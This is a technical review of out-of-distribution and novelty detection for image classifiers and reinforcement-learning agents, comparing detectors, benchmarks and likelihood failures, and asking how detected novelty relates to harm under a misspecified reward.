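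Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum rule on the grounds that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. But a person would also recognize the dog, and the network often doesn't. Their standard ResNet-50 classified 76% of the original familiar images correctly but only 54% of the enlarged set. The rule counts an alarm on a dog as false even when the network has misclassified the dog. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. The disagreement is about the purpose of an alarm. A detector used to collect examples of new categories should ignore blur, while one used to decide whether to trust an answer should ignore blur only if the answer is still right.

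### What detectors react to

Testing a detector on new categories from another source mixes semantic and covariate shift, because the photographs differ in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to keep the style nearly constant. They took new categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand categories come, so the same procedure had produced all the photographs. They dropped every category that contains a familiar one or falls under one. They also dropped all living things, because the collection's hierarchy is inconsistent there (it does not list cattle under herbivores), and look-alikes such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins in a photograph. After twenty hours of selecting by hand and six hours of checking, 31,807 images in 637 categories remained.

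They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score such as energy, and ViM adds a measure of how far the features fall outside the directions that the training features occupy. Each column below gives the AUROC for distinguishing photographs of new categories from one kind of familiar image.

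| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored the familiar thing as more novel than the new one. With the nearest-neighbour score, a sketch of a known object received a higher novelty score than a photograph of an unknown object about 74% of the time. Plain confidence did best. ViM had beaten confidence by 0.889 to 0.846 on an older test set from a different source, but not on ImageNet-OOD.

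Energy, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to renditions than to new categories, even at equal measured distances from the training photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour with a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. They then sorted the renditions and the new categories into a hundred groups each by that distance. If the network's distances are a fair measure of difference, greater distance alone does not explain the stronger reaction to renditions.

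Zooming in on an ostrich in a photograph was enough to make the image rank as much less familiar under Energy, ViM and ReAct. Before the zoom, confidence and these three scores all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, which show new categories. Afterward, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, which ranked the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The image ranked above only 83.7% under Energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. The experimenters chose this image as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such drops occur.

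Part of the reaction to blur and noise does not come from learning. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky repeated the test on five networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than another. The new categories scored at chance, as they should, but blurred photographs still scored as novel and noisy ones as familiar.

Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar pattern on other new categories, using a network's highest raw class score as the detector. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.867 on artistic renditions, compared with 0.803 on easy new categories and 0.751 on hard ones. It reached only 0.679 on corrupted photographs, so a change of appearance is not always easier to detect than new content.

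The results also change if the task is to find the classifier's mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky regraded the detectors, counting an image as novel if the classifier got it wrong, which makes every image from a new category novel by definition. With renditions as the familiar images, the AUROC of plain confidence rose from 0.480 to 0.761, and no other detector beat it on any of the datasets. The classifier had been wrong about many of the renditions that were flagged as novel.

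### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Those results are from 2023 and used convolutional networks that were already a few years old. Larger networks do much better when only the category is new. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD of 0.856 with ResNet-50 and 0.962 with EVA-02, a large transformer. On its own set of 655 novel images, which come from ImageNet's validation photographs, the best AUROC was only 0.842. Both tests leave the appearance of the familiar images unchanged, so they don't show whether the larger networks would also avoid flagging a sketch of a dog as novel.

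Where appearance does change, common detection scores remain weak. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports average AUROCs between 0.634 and 0.716 for seven of these scores on covariate-shifted versions of five standard test sets. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a new way to adjust a network's activations, which did about as well as its rivals in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet. The best rival was a version of ASH, a 2022 method that removes a large part of the activations. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary classifier with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. This raised classification accuracy on the full-spectrum ImageNet test by 10–20%, but two existing detectors still beat it at detecting novelty there.

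The full-spectrum test also has a flaw, because it changes the appearance of the familiar images but not the novel ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) corrects this with a version that applies the same changes to both.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that larger models and more data will not remove the underlying problem. A detector built on a classifier measures the classifier's uncertainty or the distance between its features, and neither is a measure of whether an input comes from a different distribution. The high scores of EVA-02 are compatible with this, because scale can greatly reduce the average error and still leave errors that no threshold removes.

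An agent that must treat a new object differently from a change of light also has to identify which of them it has detected. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, different novel distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of any single-number score. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score detected novelty with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a classifier given only this score identified which of five kinds of novelty an image belonged to just 50% of the time. Combining ten detectors' scores raised this to 71%. That matched the method Jaziri and colleagues propose, which tracks several statistics while a generative model removes noise from the image. On ImageNet their method did better, at 62% against 34%.

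### Sensory and semantic anomalies

A reinforcement-learning agent has no list of labels, so the definitions above do not apply directly. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) instead define anomalies in terms of a Markov decision process's states, actions, reward function $R(s,a)$ and transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a camera lens, changes the agent's observations but not the transition function. A semantic anomaly, such as stronger gravity, changes the transition function.

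Their test environments show how similar sensory and semantic anomalies can be, since the same kind of noise produces either one depending on where it is added. Noise added to the observation after each step is a sensory anomaly, because the environment behaves as before and only the sensor is faulty. Noise added to the state before each step is a semantic anomaly, because the environment itself behaves differently.

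Neither definition mentions $R$, so two faults can both be sensory anomalies even though only one of them does harm. Suppose a blue film covers the yard robot's lens, so that the share of blue $b$ is 1 everywhere. The designed reward $10b - d$ becomes $10 - d$, which is still highest on the platform, and the robot parks where it should. Suppose instead that a fault turns the picture blue only in the shade, and that a patch of shade lies 2 metres from the platform. Like the blue tarpaulin, the shade then earns more designed reward than the platform, and the robot parks in the shade.

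Stronger gravity might make the robot clumsy even though its designed reward still matches exactly what the designer wants. An alarm would then be useful, but the robot would need to relearn how to move, and changing the reward would not help. Wet cement fits neither definition, because the camera shows it accurately and the physics of the yard has not changed. The robot has reached a state that it never visited in training.

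### Testing the analogy with reward

Wang, Vaze and Han motivate their two axes, semantic and covariate shift, with the example of a self-driving car that learned to recognize other cars by day. A bicycle is a new category for it, which is a semantic shift. Driving at night is a covariate shift. The categories are familiar, but the car's performance is likely to drop, so novelty can be harmful even without a new category.

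| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| New category | A bicycle in the car's lane | A hot-air balloon above the skyline |
| Familiar category | Cars and pedestrians at night | Cars in a new paint colour |

A perfect detector of new categories would stop the car for a harmless balloon but let it keep driving in dangerous darkness. A full-spectrum benchmark would score the detector as correct in both cases.

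The night case also shows that harm depends on both the agent and the scene. Suppose the car's designed reward subtracts points for each near miss with a pedestrian its software detects. In the dark the software detects fewer people, so the designed reward goes up as the driving gets worse. The same night might be harmless for a car with a thermal camera. Some tests therefore flag covariate shift only when a model's predictions become unreliable, for example when the predictions of several models begin to diverge.

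For an agent, the natural measure of harm is regret, the intended reward it loses by following the designed one. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximizes the designed reward in the new situation, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_\pi r(\pi) - r(\hat\pi)$$

The yard robot loses 5 − (−15) = 20 points when wet cement is on the straight path, and 5 − (−2) = 7 points when the fault turns shade blue. It loses nothing when wet cement is beside the path, although the cement is a new category in both places. Regret depends on where the designed reward leads the agent, and that information isn't in any list of classes.

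Reward can also differ within a category. Wet and dry cement belong to the same category, but the robot loses 20 points for driving across wet cement and none once it has set. If the training yard had contained dry cement, the robot's detector could treat wet cement as familiar and still be right about the category. Conversely, thousands of new categories can all have a value of zero.

Redefining semantic attributes as those on which the intended reward depends, and all others as covariate, would only partly save the analogy. A detector that reacted only to changes in semantic attributes would respond to mentioned and unmentioned features and ignore nuisance features. But it would also ignore the blue tarpaulin, which does harm because the designed reward depends on blue, even though the intended reward doesn't. An image classifier has the same weakness when it relies on backgrounds to recognize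 birds, and its list of categories doesn't reveal that reliance.

Distance from the training data does not determine which changes a detector should ignore, so someone has to supply that information through labels, rewards or answers to questions. The familiar examples in the test data should also include harmless changes, such as dusk. Otherwise, a detector that reacts only to dusk can score well if all the harmful scenes in the test happen to be dark.

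Such a test is harder to build for reward than for categories. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky needed 26 hours to separate new categories from familiar ones, even though they started from a hierarchy in which every category already had a name. Nobody has a hierarchy of the things that matter to an intended reward, so the designer would have to judge each change herself, including changes to features she left out of the designed reward because she had never thought of them.

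## Measuring novelty in raw observations

A designer who cannot list the changes that matter could measure novelty on everything the sensors record. The input is then an image's pixel values or, in many simulators, a state vector, which is a short list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The detector does not take the task into account, so a large harmless change can easily score higher than a small harmful one.

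### The arithmetic of false alarms

In a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a change in lighting that brightens every pixel by 0.1 produces a squared distance from the original of $7056 \times 0.1^2 = 70.56$. A new object that covers 6 by 6 pixels and raises each by 0.8 produces a squared distance of only $36 \times 0.8^2 = 23.04$. The lighting change therefore scores about three times as high as the object. Any threshold low enough to detect the object also flags a uniform brightening of more than 0.057.

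Mahalanobis scaling can correct this, but only if the light varied during training. Suppose each of the $n$ pixels has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the light adds one random amount, with variance $\tau^2$, to all of them. A uniform brightening by $\delta$ then adds, on average,

$$\frac{n\delta^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}$$

to the score. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the two changes add the following amounts.

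| Light during training | Brightening by 0.1 | New object |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\tau = 0$) | 28,224 | 9,216 |
| Slightly varied ($\tau = 0.01$) | 100 | 9,169 |
| Widely varied ($\tau = 0.1$) | 1 | 9,169 |

In this Gaussian model, familiar images score 7,056 on average with a standard deviation of 119, so a threshold of about 7,250 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The object triggers the alarm in every row. If the lighting was constant during training, a brightening of 0.01 adds 282 to the score and triggers the alarm on about 75% of frames. A brightening of 0.1 triggers it on about 20% of frames if the lighting varied slightly, and on about the usual 5% if it varied widely. False alarms depend on how varied the training data is, as well as on the space in which novelty is measured.

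The same scaling can also hide harm when the training data is varied. If puddles often darkened the ground in the training yard, the scaling would lower the score of wet cement. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. It has about 25 million distinct entries for 7,056 pixels, compared with 55 for a state vector of ten numbers. The pixel matrix has no inverse if it is estimated from 7,056 images or fewer.

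### Density, reconstruction and prediction

A single Gaussian describes images poorly, so most detectors on raw inputs use neural networks.

| Detector | Input | What the network learns | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | An image or state | A probability density over inputs | The input has low density |
| Reconstruction | An image or state | To rebuild a compressed or noisy input | The rebuilt copy is poor |
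| Transition prediction | A state, usually an action, and the next state | To predict the next state | The prediction was wrong |

Density models differ in how they compute the density. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn images into samples from a simple distribution $p_z$, which gives

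$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The novelty score is $-\log p(x)$.

Reconstruction error on pixels follows the earlier arithmetic. A network that reconstructs a brightened frame at its usual brightness has an error of 70.56, and one that leaves the new object out of its reconstruction has an error of 23.04. If a network reconstructs both frames accurately, its error is low for both and it detects neither change.

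Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, measured how strongly such detectors react to brightness. They trained them on CIFAR-10 and tested them on brightened copies of its test images. The average AUROC was 0.67 for a flow's likelihood, 0.56 for a variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, and 0.89 for an autoencoder with an added adversarial loss. It was 0.47 for a diffusion model whose reconstructions they compared in another network's features. The 0.89 was the best result for their goal of catching faulty images, but it would be the worst for an agent whose task doesn't depend on the light.

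Transition prediction measures how much what happens next differs from what the model predicted. The yard robot may therefore drive into wet cement without raising an alarm, because its model predicted exactly that motion, yet raise one when it skids harmlessly on ice.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

The proposal to flag low-density inputs dates to at least 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that it can fail completely. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the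 average log-likelihood of house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher.

An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers, so the reversal occurred in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal by variance. The two image sets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. Let $p$ be the model's density, $Q$ the distribution of house numbers and $P$ that of CIFAR-10. If both have mean $x_0$, then approximately

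$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big]$$

The log-density curves downwards around its peak and the house numbers have smaller variances, so both factors are negative and the gap is positive. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the gap is positive whatever weights the model learns. The Gaussian detector above has the same flaw, since it gives an image identical to the training average a score of zero, while familiar images average 7,056.

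As this explanation predicts, moving pixels towards grey raised the likelihood of both image sets. Fog or a dusty lens could therefore make a dangerous scene score as more familiar. In tests by Viviers and colleagues, Glow's likelihood detected added noise perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.022 on the strongest loss of contrast. They also tried a score that adds the distances of the likelihood and its gradient from their training averages, so that unusually high values count as well as unusually low ones. This raised Glow's average AUROC over 19 kinds of alteration from below 0.60 to 0.69.

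### Correcting for the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a related failure on DNA sequences. Their model's likelihood separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

Like the full-spectrum score of Yang, Zhou and Liu, their correction assumes that an input has two independent parts, here a background $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$. They train a second model $p_0$ on copies of the data in which random symbols, usually 10–20% of them, have been replaced. This destroys the meaningful patterns but keeps the general statistics. If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels from the ratio:

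$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

A low ratio indicates novelty. Ren and colleagues report that the ratio significantly outperformed plain likelihood on images and DNA. They tuned the replacement rate on other novel data, but found simulated novel data could be used instead.

A more general argument for using a ratio is that density depends on the units of measurement. Rescaling pixel values non-linearly can change which of two images has the higher density. But it changes an image's density by the same factor under the model of the training data and the model of the comparison data, so the ratio stays the same. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) therefore defends likelihood ratios as a principled method, and treats the meaningful features of the training data as those absent from the comparison data. The designer must still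 choose the comparison data, which determines which differences between images cancel in the ratio.

That choice can make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background model's log-likelihood widens the average gap between familiar and novel inputs only if that model gives novel inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) warns that its own likelihood ratio, which also targets high-level features, would probably fail on novelty in low-level statistics. Wet cement may differ from dry cement mainly in colour and texture, and a background correction could cancel those differences.

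Researchers have since tried many other repairs. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects for how simple an image is, without training a background model. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained models usually detect novelty better than fully trained ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the failure. Some hold that typical images are not the ones with the highest density, while others blame errors in the fitted density, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the reversal as a limitation of likelihood scores.

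The pixels may contribute little to the success of one recent fix for flow likelihoods. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, uses a pretrained network to compare each image with stored training images, and perturbs the less similar images more strongly. The flow then assigns higher likelihoods to familiar images than to novel ones, as it should. This works even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, in which case all the information about novelty comes from the pretrained network's features.

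The reversal is much rarer in short lists of numbers than in images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on 47 tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. However, they define failure relative to other methods, so they don't count a table on which the flow scored below 0.5, because most of the other methods did too. State vectors resemble these tables in size, but the study didn't test agents.

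### Detectors on state vectors

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduce the history of each state variable to two statistics. Over the last ten steps they compute the variable's mean and the similarity of its latest value $x_{10}$ to the earlier ones:

$$k = s\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10} - x_i)^2\Big)$$

Here $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. The mean responds to a lasting shift, and the similarity responds to a change in short-term movement. For each variable, an isolation forest scores this pair of values by how quickly random splits separate it from the other pairs. The final score is the average over all variables.

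DEEDEE was trained on 45 episodes and tested on 100, each with an anomaly starting partway through. Noise correlated over time disturbed either the observations or the state. DEEDEE beat PEDM, an ensemble that predicts transitions, in 23 of 24 noise settings. The paper reports a win in all 24, but its results table contains an exception. DEEDEE also beat DEXTER, which uses 794 statistics per variable, in 16 of the 24 settings, and trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM was far better at detecting some changes in dynamics. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it scored 0.95–0.99 on four of five severe changes, while DEEDEE scored 0.65–0.72.

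The tests included no deliberately harmless change. The experimenters set the noise levels by how much they reduced the agent's reward, so every level did some harm. The lightest level comes closest to a harmless control. These are DEEDEE's AUROCs for observation noise that is correlated from one step to the next.

| Reward lost | Cartpole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
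| 50% | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Noise that reduced the reward by 1% was almost as easy to detect as noise that reduced it by half. An alarm from this detector is therefore weak evidence of serious harm.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, train five conditional variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one. The detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors on a new transition reach the $\delta$-quantile of the errors on training transitions, where $\delta$ is a chosen parameter. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

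The calibration data contain no novel transitions, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about them. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single network would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. It would flag novel transitions at least as often if their errors tended to be at least as large, but it can miss a novel transition that is easy to reconstruct. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and to reduce them they require all five of their networks to agree. This also weakens the guarantee, because a small error from any one network cancels the alarm.

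Prashant and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated environments with 2,000 episodes each. Half the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had randomly perturbed actions or random physical parameters such as gravity. The AUROC on altered environments ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, above the best rival in each case. They measured false alarms only in unaltered environments, so this study also did not test whether the detector ignores harmless changes. A pole-balancing agent trained with gravity at 10 and tested at 9.9 would count as facing novelty even if it balanced the pole equally well. They also assume that each state has the same reward in training and deployment, so they do not study cases where the designed reward becomes a worse guide to what the designer wants.

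### The case for raw observations

A detector that uses raw images can potentially detect the most kinds of novelty, including novelty in features the designer never thought of. State vectors are less complete because an engineer has already chosen which variables they include.

But a score can still miss a difference that the pixels contain. Suppose wet cement darkens a patch of 6 by 6 pixels by 0.1. In the Gaussian example, this adds 144 to a score whose standard deviation is 119, and the detector catches it about a third of the time. If the designer knew which 36 pixels to check, she could apply the same formula to them alone. Familiar patches would then average 36, with a threshold of about 51, and the cement would raise the average to 180, so the detector would almost never miss it. The full score often misses the cement because the other 7,020 pixels add noise but no information about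 it.

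## Measuring novelty in general-purpose learned features

A designer rarely knows which 36 pixels to check, but a neural network can compress the image before a detector scores it. General-purpose encoders do this without using the agent's reward. One is DINOv2, which was trained without labels and did well in the full-spectrum tests. Its largest version turns each image into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a detector can measure the distance between the lists for different images. The network's training determines what information about the image the list contains.

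### What each kind of training keeps

| Encoder | Training favours | Training lets the encoder drop |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Whatever lowers the pixel error of the rebuilt image | Small or faint details |
| DINOv2 | What different views of one photograph share | Differences between those views |
| CLIP | What tells one caption from another | What captions leave out |
| World model | What helps to predict the next observation | Details that add little to the prediction error |

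In the earlier calculation, an autoencoder that does not encode the brightening has about three times the error of one that does not encode the new object. If both changes were equally common in training and the compressed code could represent only one, it would represent the brightening.

*DINOv2* (2023) describes training with two networks, a student and a teacher, that receive different crops of the same photograph. Each network has an extra output stage, called a head, which turns its features into probabilities over a set of learned prototypes. The student learns to match the teacher by minimizing

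$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ and $p_{s,i}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for prototype $i$. The teacher's head is a moving average of the student's past versions. A second objective hides patches of the image from the student, which must predict the teacher's output for them. A third term pushes the features of different images apart. In a test of image retrieval, this term raised the score from 55.6 to 63.9, which suggests that it would also help nearest-neighbour detectors.

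The first objective penalizes any difference between the outputs for two views. Many training recipes in this family also change the colours of each view at random, so the network learns to give similar outputs whatever the colour. Suppose a lamp on the yard robot's platform turns from green to red when the charger is faulty. If the encoder maps both colours to the same features, no score computed from those features can detect the fault. In practice, the encoder usually loses only some of the colour information, because the objective matches the head's outputs and the features beneath the head can retain more. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of these methods, calls their reliance on hand-crafted changes of view an important limitation.

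CLIP is trained to make a photograph's features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. Few captions mention moderate changes in lighting or whether cement is wet, so this training does little to make the features encode either, even though wet cement can matter for reward.

The way a detector uses the features also matters. DINOv2 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and produces a feature vector for each. If these vectors are averaged, an object that fills one patch has a weight of only 1/256, although the network also passes some information between patches. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares several detectors built on DINO features on photographs of industrial products. With a small DINOv2 network, AnomalyDINO, which compares patches with stored familiar ones,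 reached an AUROC of 0.989. DINO-DPMM, which fits a mixture model to the features, reached only 0.307, so it usually ranked defects as more familiar than normal material. AnomalyDINO's area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when false alarms outnumber real defects, was only 0.42.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in five simulated houses. To find out which changes of appearance disrupt an agent, they then changed one aspect of a house's appearance at a time, keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same. The reward depended on reaching the object, the distance to it and the time taken, so it was as good a guide after the changes as before.

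The table gives the share of successful runs for agents all trained with PPO. One agent learned its own encoder from the reward, and the others used frozen encoders. Of these, MAE learned to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images, and I-JEPA learned to predict the features of the hidden parts.

| Change | Learned from reward | MAE | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
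| Clutter | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Lighting | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sky | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Other objects | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Goal object | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The MAE and I-JEPA agents differ only in their encoders' training objective. New lighting lowered success with MAE, which is trained to reconstruct pixel values, but not with I-JEPA. This fits the argument that reconstructing pixels makes an encoder retain information about lighting, although the gap is small and the results vary a lot between houses. Changing the lighting or sky barely affected success with DINOv2, but repainting the walls, floors and ceilings lowered it by 20 points.

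The size of a change in the image was a poor predictor of how much success fell. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the colour distribution by about one grey level out of 255, yet success for the agent that learned its own encoder fell from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted it by about five grey levels but barely reduced that agent's success. Among the repainted houses, the size of the colour shift had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the loss of success.

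Srivastava and colleagues measured success and did not test any detector. They point out that an agent can succeed even though its internal state has changed, so DINOv2 features might still trigger an alarm in new lighting. In the repainted house, by contrast, an alarm would correctly warn that the agent may get lost, but a designer who responded by checking the reward would find nothing wrong with it.

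General-purpose encoders are also sensitive to lighting changes on real robots. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) reports that success fell with every encoder tested when the experimenters added a bulb or dimmed the lights.

### Random network distillation

Novelty can also be detected with untrained features. Random network distillation uses a network whose weights are random and never change. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) introduced the method to reward game-playing agents for visiting unfamiliar states.

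The method starts with two networks. The target $f$ has random, frozen weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers on the agent's past observations. The novelty score of a new observation $x$ is the predictor's error:

$$s(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The predictor's error should be small near the training data and larger elsewhere. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the lower the error on new examples of it.

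A predictor could in principle copy the target perfectly, in which case nothing would look novel. A linear version shows why training usually stops short of this. Let the target be $f(x) = Wx$ and the predictor $\hat f(x) = Vx$, with random starting weights $V_0$. Gradient descent changes $V$ only in directions that the training inputs span. After training, the two networks agree there, but the predictor keeps its starting weights in all other directions. If $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside the span, then

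$$s(x) = \lVert (V_0 - W)\,x_\perp \rVert^2$$

If the weights are independent with equal variance, this score averaged over random weights is proportional to $\lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$. If the input is raw pixels and the training span contains neither the brightening nor the new object from the earlier example, the brightening still scores about three times as high as the new object. Real networks are not linear, but they are also trained without any information about the task.

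Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. Their method removes the second and third because its target is a fixed function that the predictor can represent. A model that predicts the next observation makes large errors whenever the outcome is random, however often it has been trained on the situation.

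The inputs also need rescaling. The frozen target cannot adapt to their scale, so without rescaling its output may hardly vary and carry little information. Burda and colleagues subtract each input's mean, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. But clipping gives readings six and sixty standard deviations above the mean the same value, so the difference between them cannot affect the score.

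In the game Montezuma's Revenge, many peaks in the novelty score coincided with important events, such as losing a life or picking up an object. Novelty often mattered there because the game's designers filled it with obstacles and useful objects, so it may not matter as often in a yard.

### Surprise in a world model

A world model predicts what an agent will observe next, given its past observations and actions. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty in the internal states of one such model, DreamerV2. The model summarizes the past as $h_t$ and represents the current situation as a latent state $z_t$. It learns to reconstruct images, predict rewards and forecast $z_t$ before the new image $x_t$ arrives. Learning to predict rewards therefore partly shapes its latent states, although the detector doesn't use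 the reward predictions.

The detector compares four predictions of $z_t$: $p_{hx}$ uses the history and the new image, $p_h$ only the history, $p_x$ only the image, and $p_0$ neither. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ measures how poorly $q$ approximates $p$, and it is zero when they are equal. The detector treats an observation as familiar if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{hx} \,\Vert\, p_h) \le \mathrm{KL}(p_{hx} \,\Vert\, p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{hx} \,\Vert\, p_x)$$

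The left side is the surprise, which is how much the new image changes the forecast. The right side is the limit, which is how much closer the image alone comes to the full prediction than no information does. To use invented numbers, a familiar frame might have a surprise of 2 and a limit of 30 − 10 = 20. In a strange scene, the forecast could be wrong and the image hard to interpret, so the surprise might rise to 25 and the limit fall to 30 − 22 = 8. The detector would then raise an alarm because the surprise exceeds the limit.

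The threshold follows from the model itself, so nobody has to tune it. Zollicoffer and colleagues caution that the bound is an approximation without a strict guarantee. KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing is novel.

They tested the detector in a grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. In unaltered environments, its false alarm rate was at most 1%. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses an ensemble of predictive models, averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. The new detector's results on altered environments varied widely.

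| Environment | Change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars turn black | at least 0.99 |
| Seaquest | The player's oxygen never runs out | at least 0.99 |
| Kangaroo | The monkeys disappear | at least 0.99 |
| Grid world | Lava appears around the goal | 0.73 |
| Boxing | One of the agent's arms stops working | 0.71 |
| Quadruped | The joints become much stiffer | 0.51 |

The detector separated black cars from the usual ones almost perfectly, although the colour changes neither the rules of the game nor the value of crossing the road. It did much worse with lava. Its accuracy therefore did not track the harm one would expect from the rules. However, the paper does not report how much each change reduced the agent's reward, and black cars might still confuse an agent that had never seen them. As in several of the studies of raw observations, the experimenters counted false alarms only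 in unaltered environments, so an alarm about the cars' colour counted as a success.

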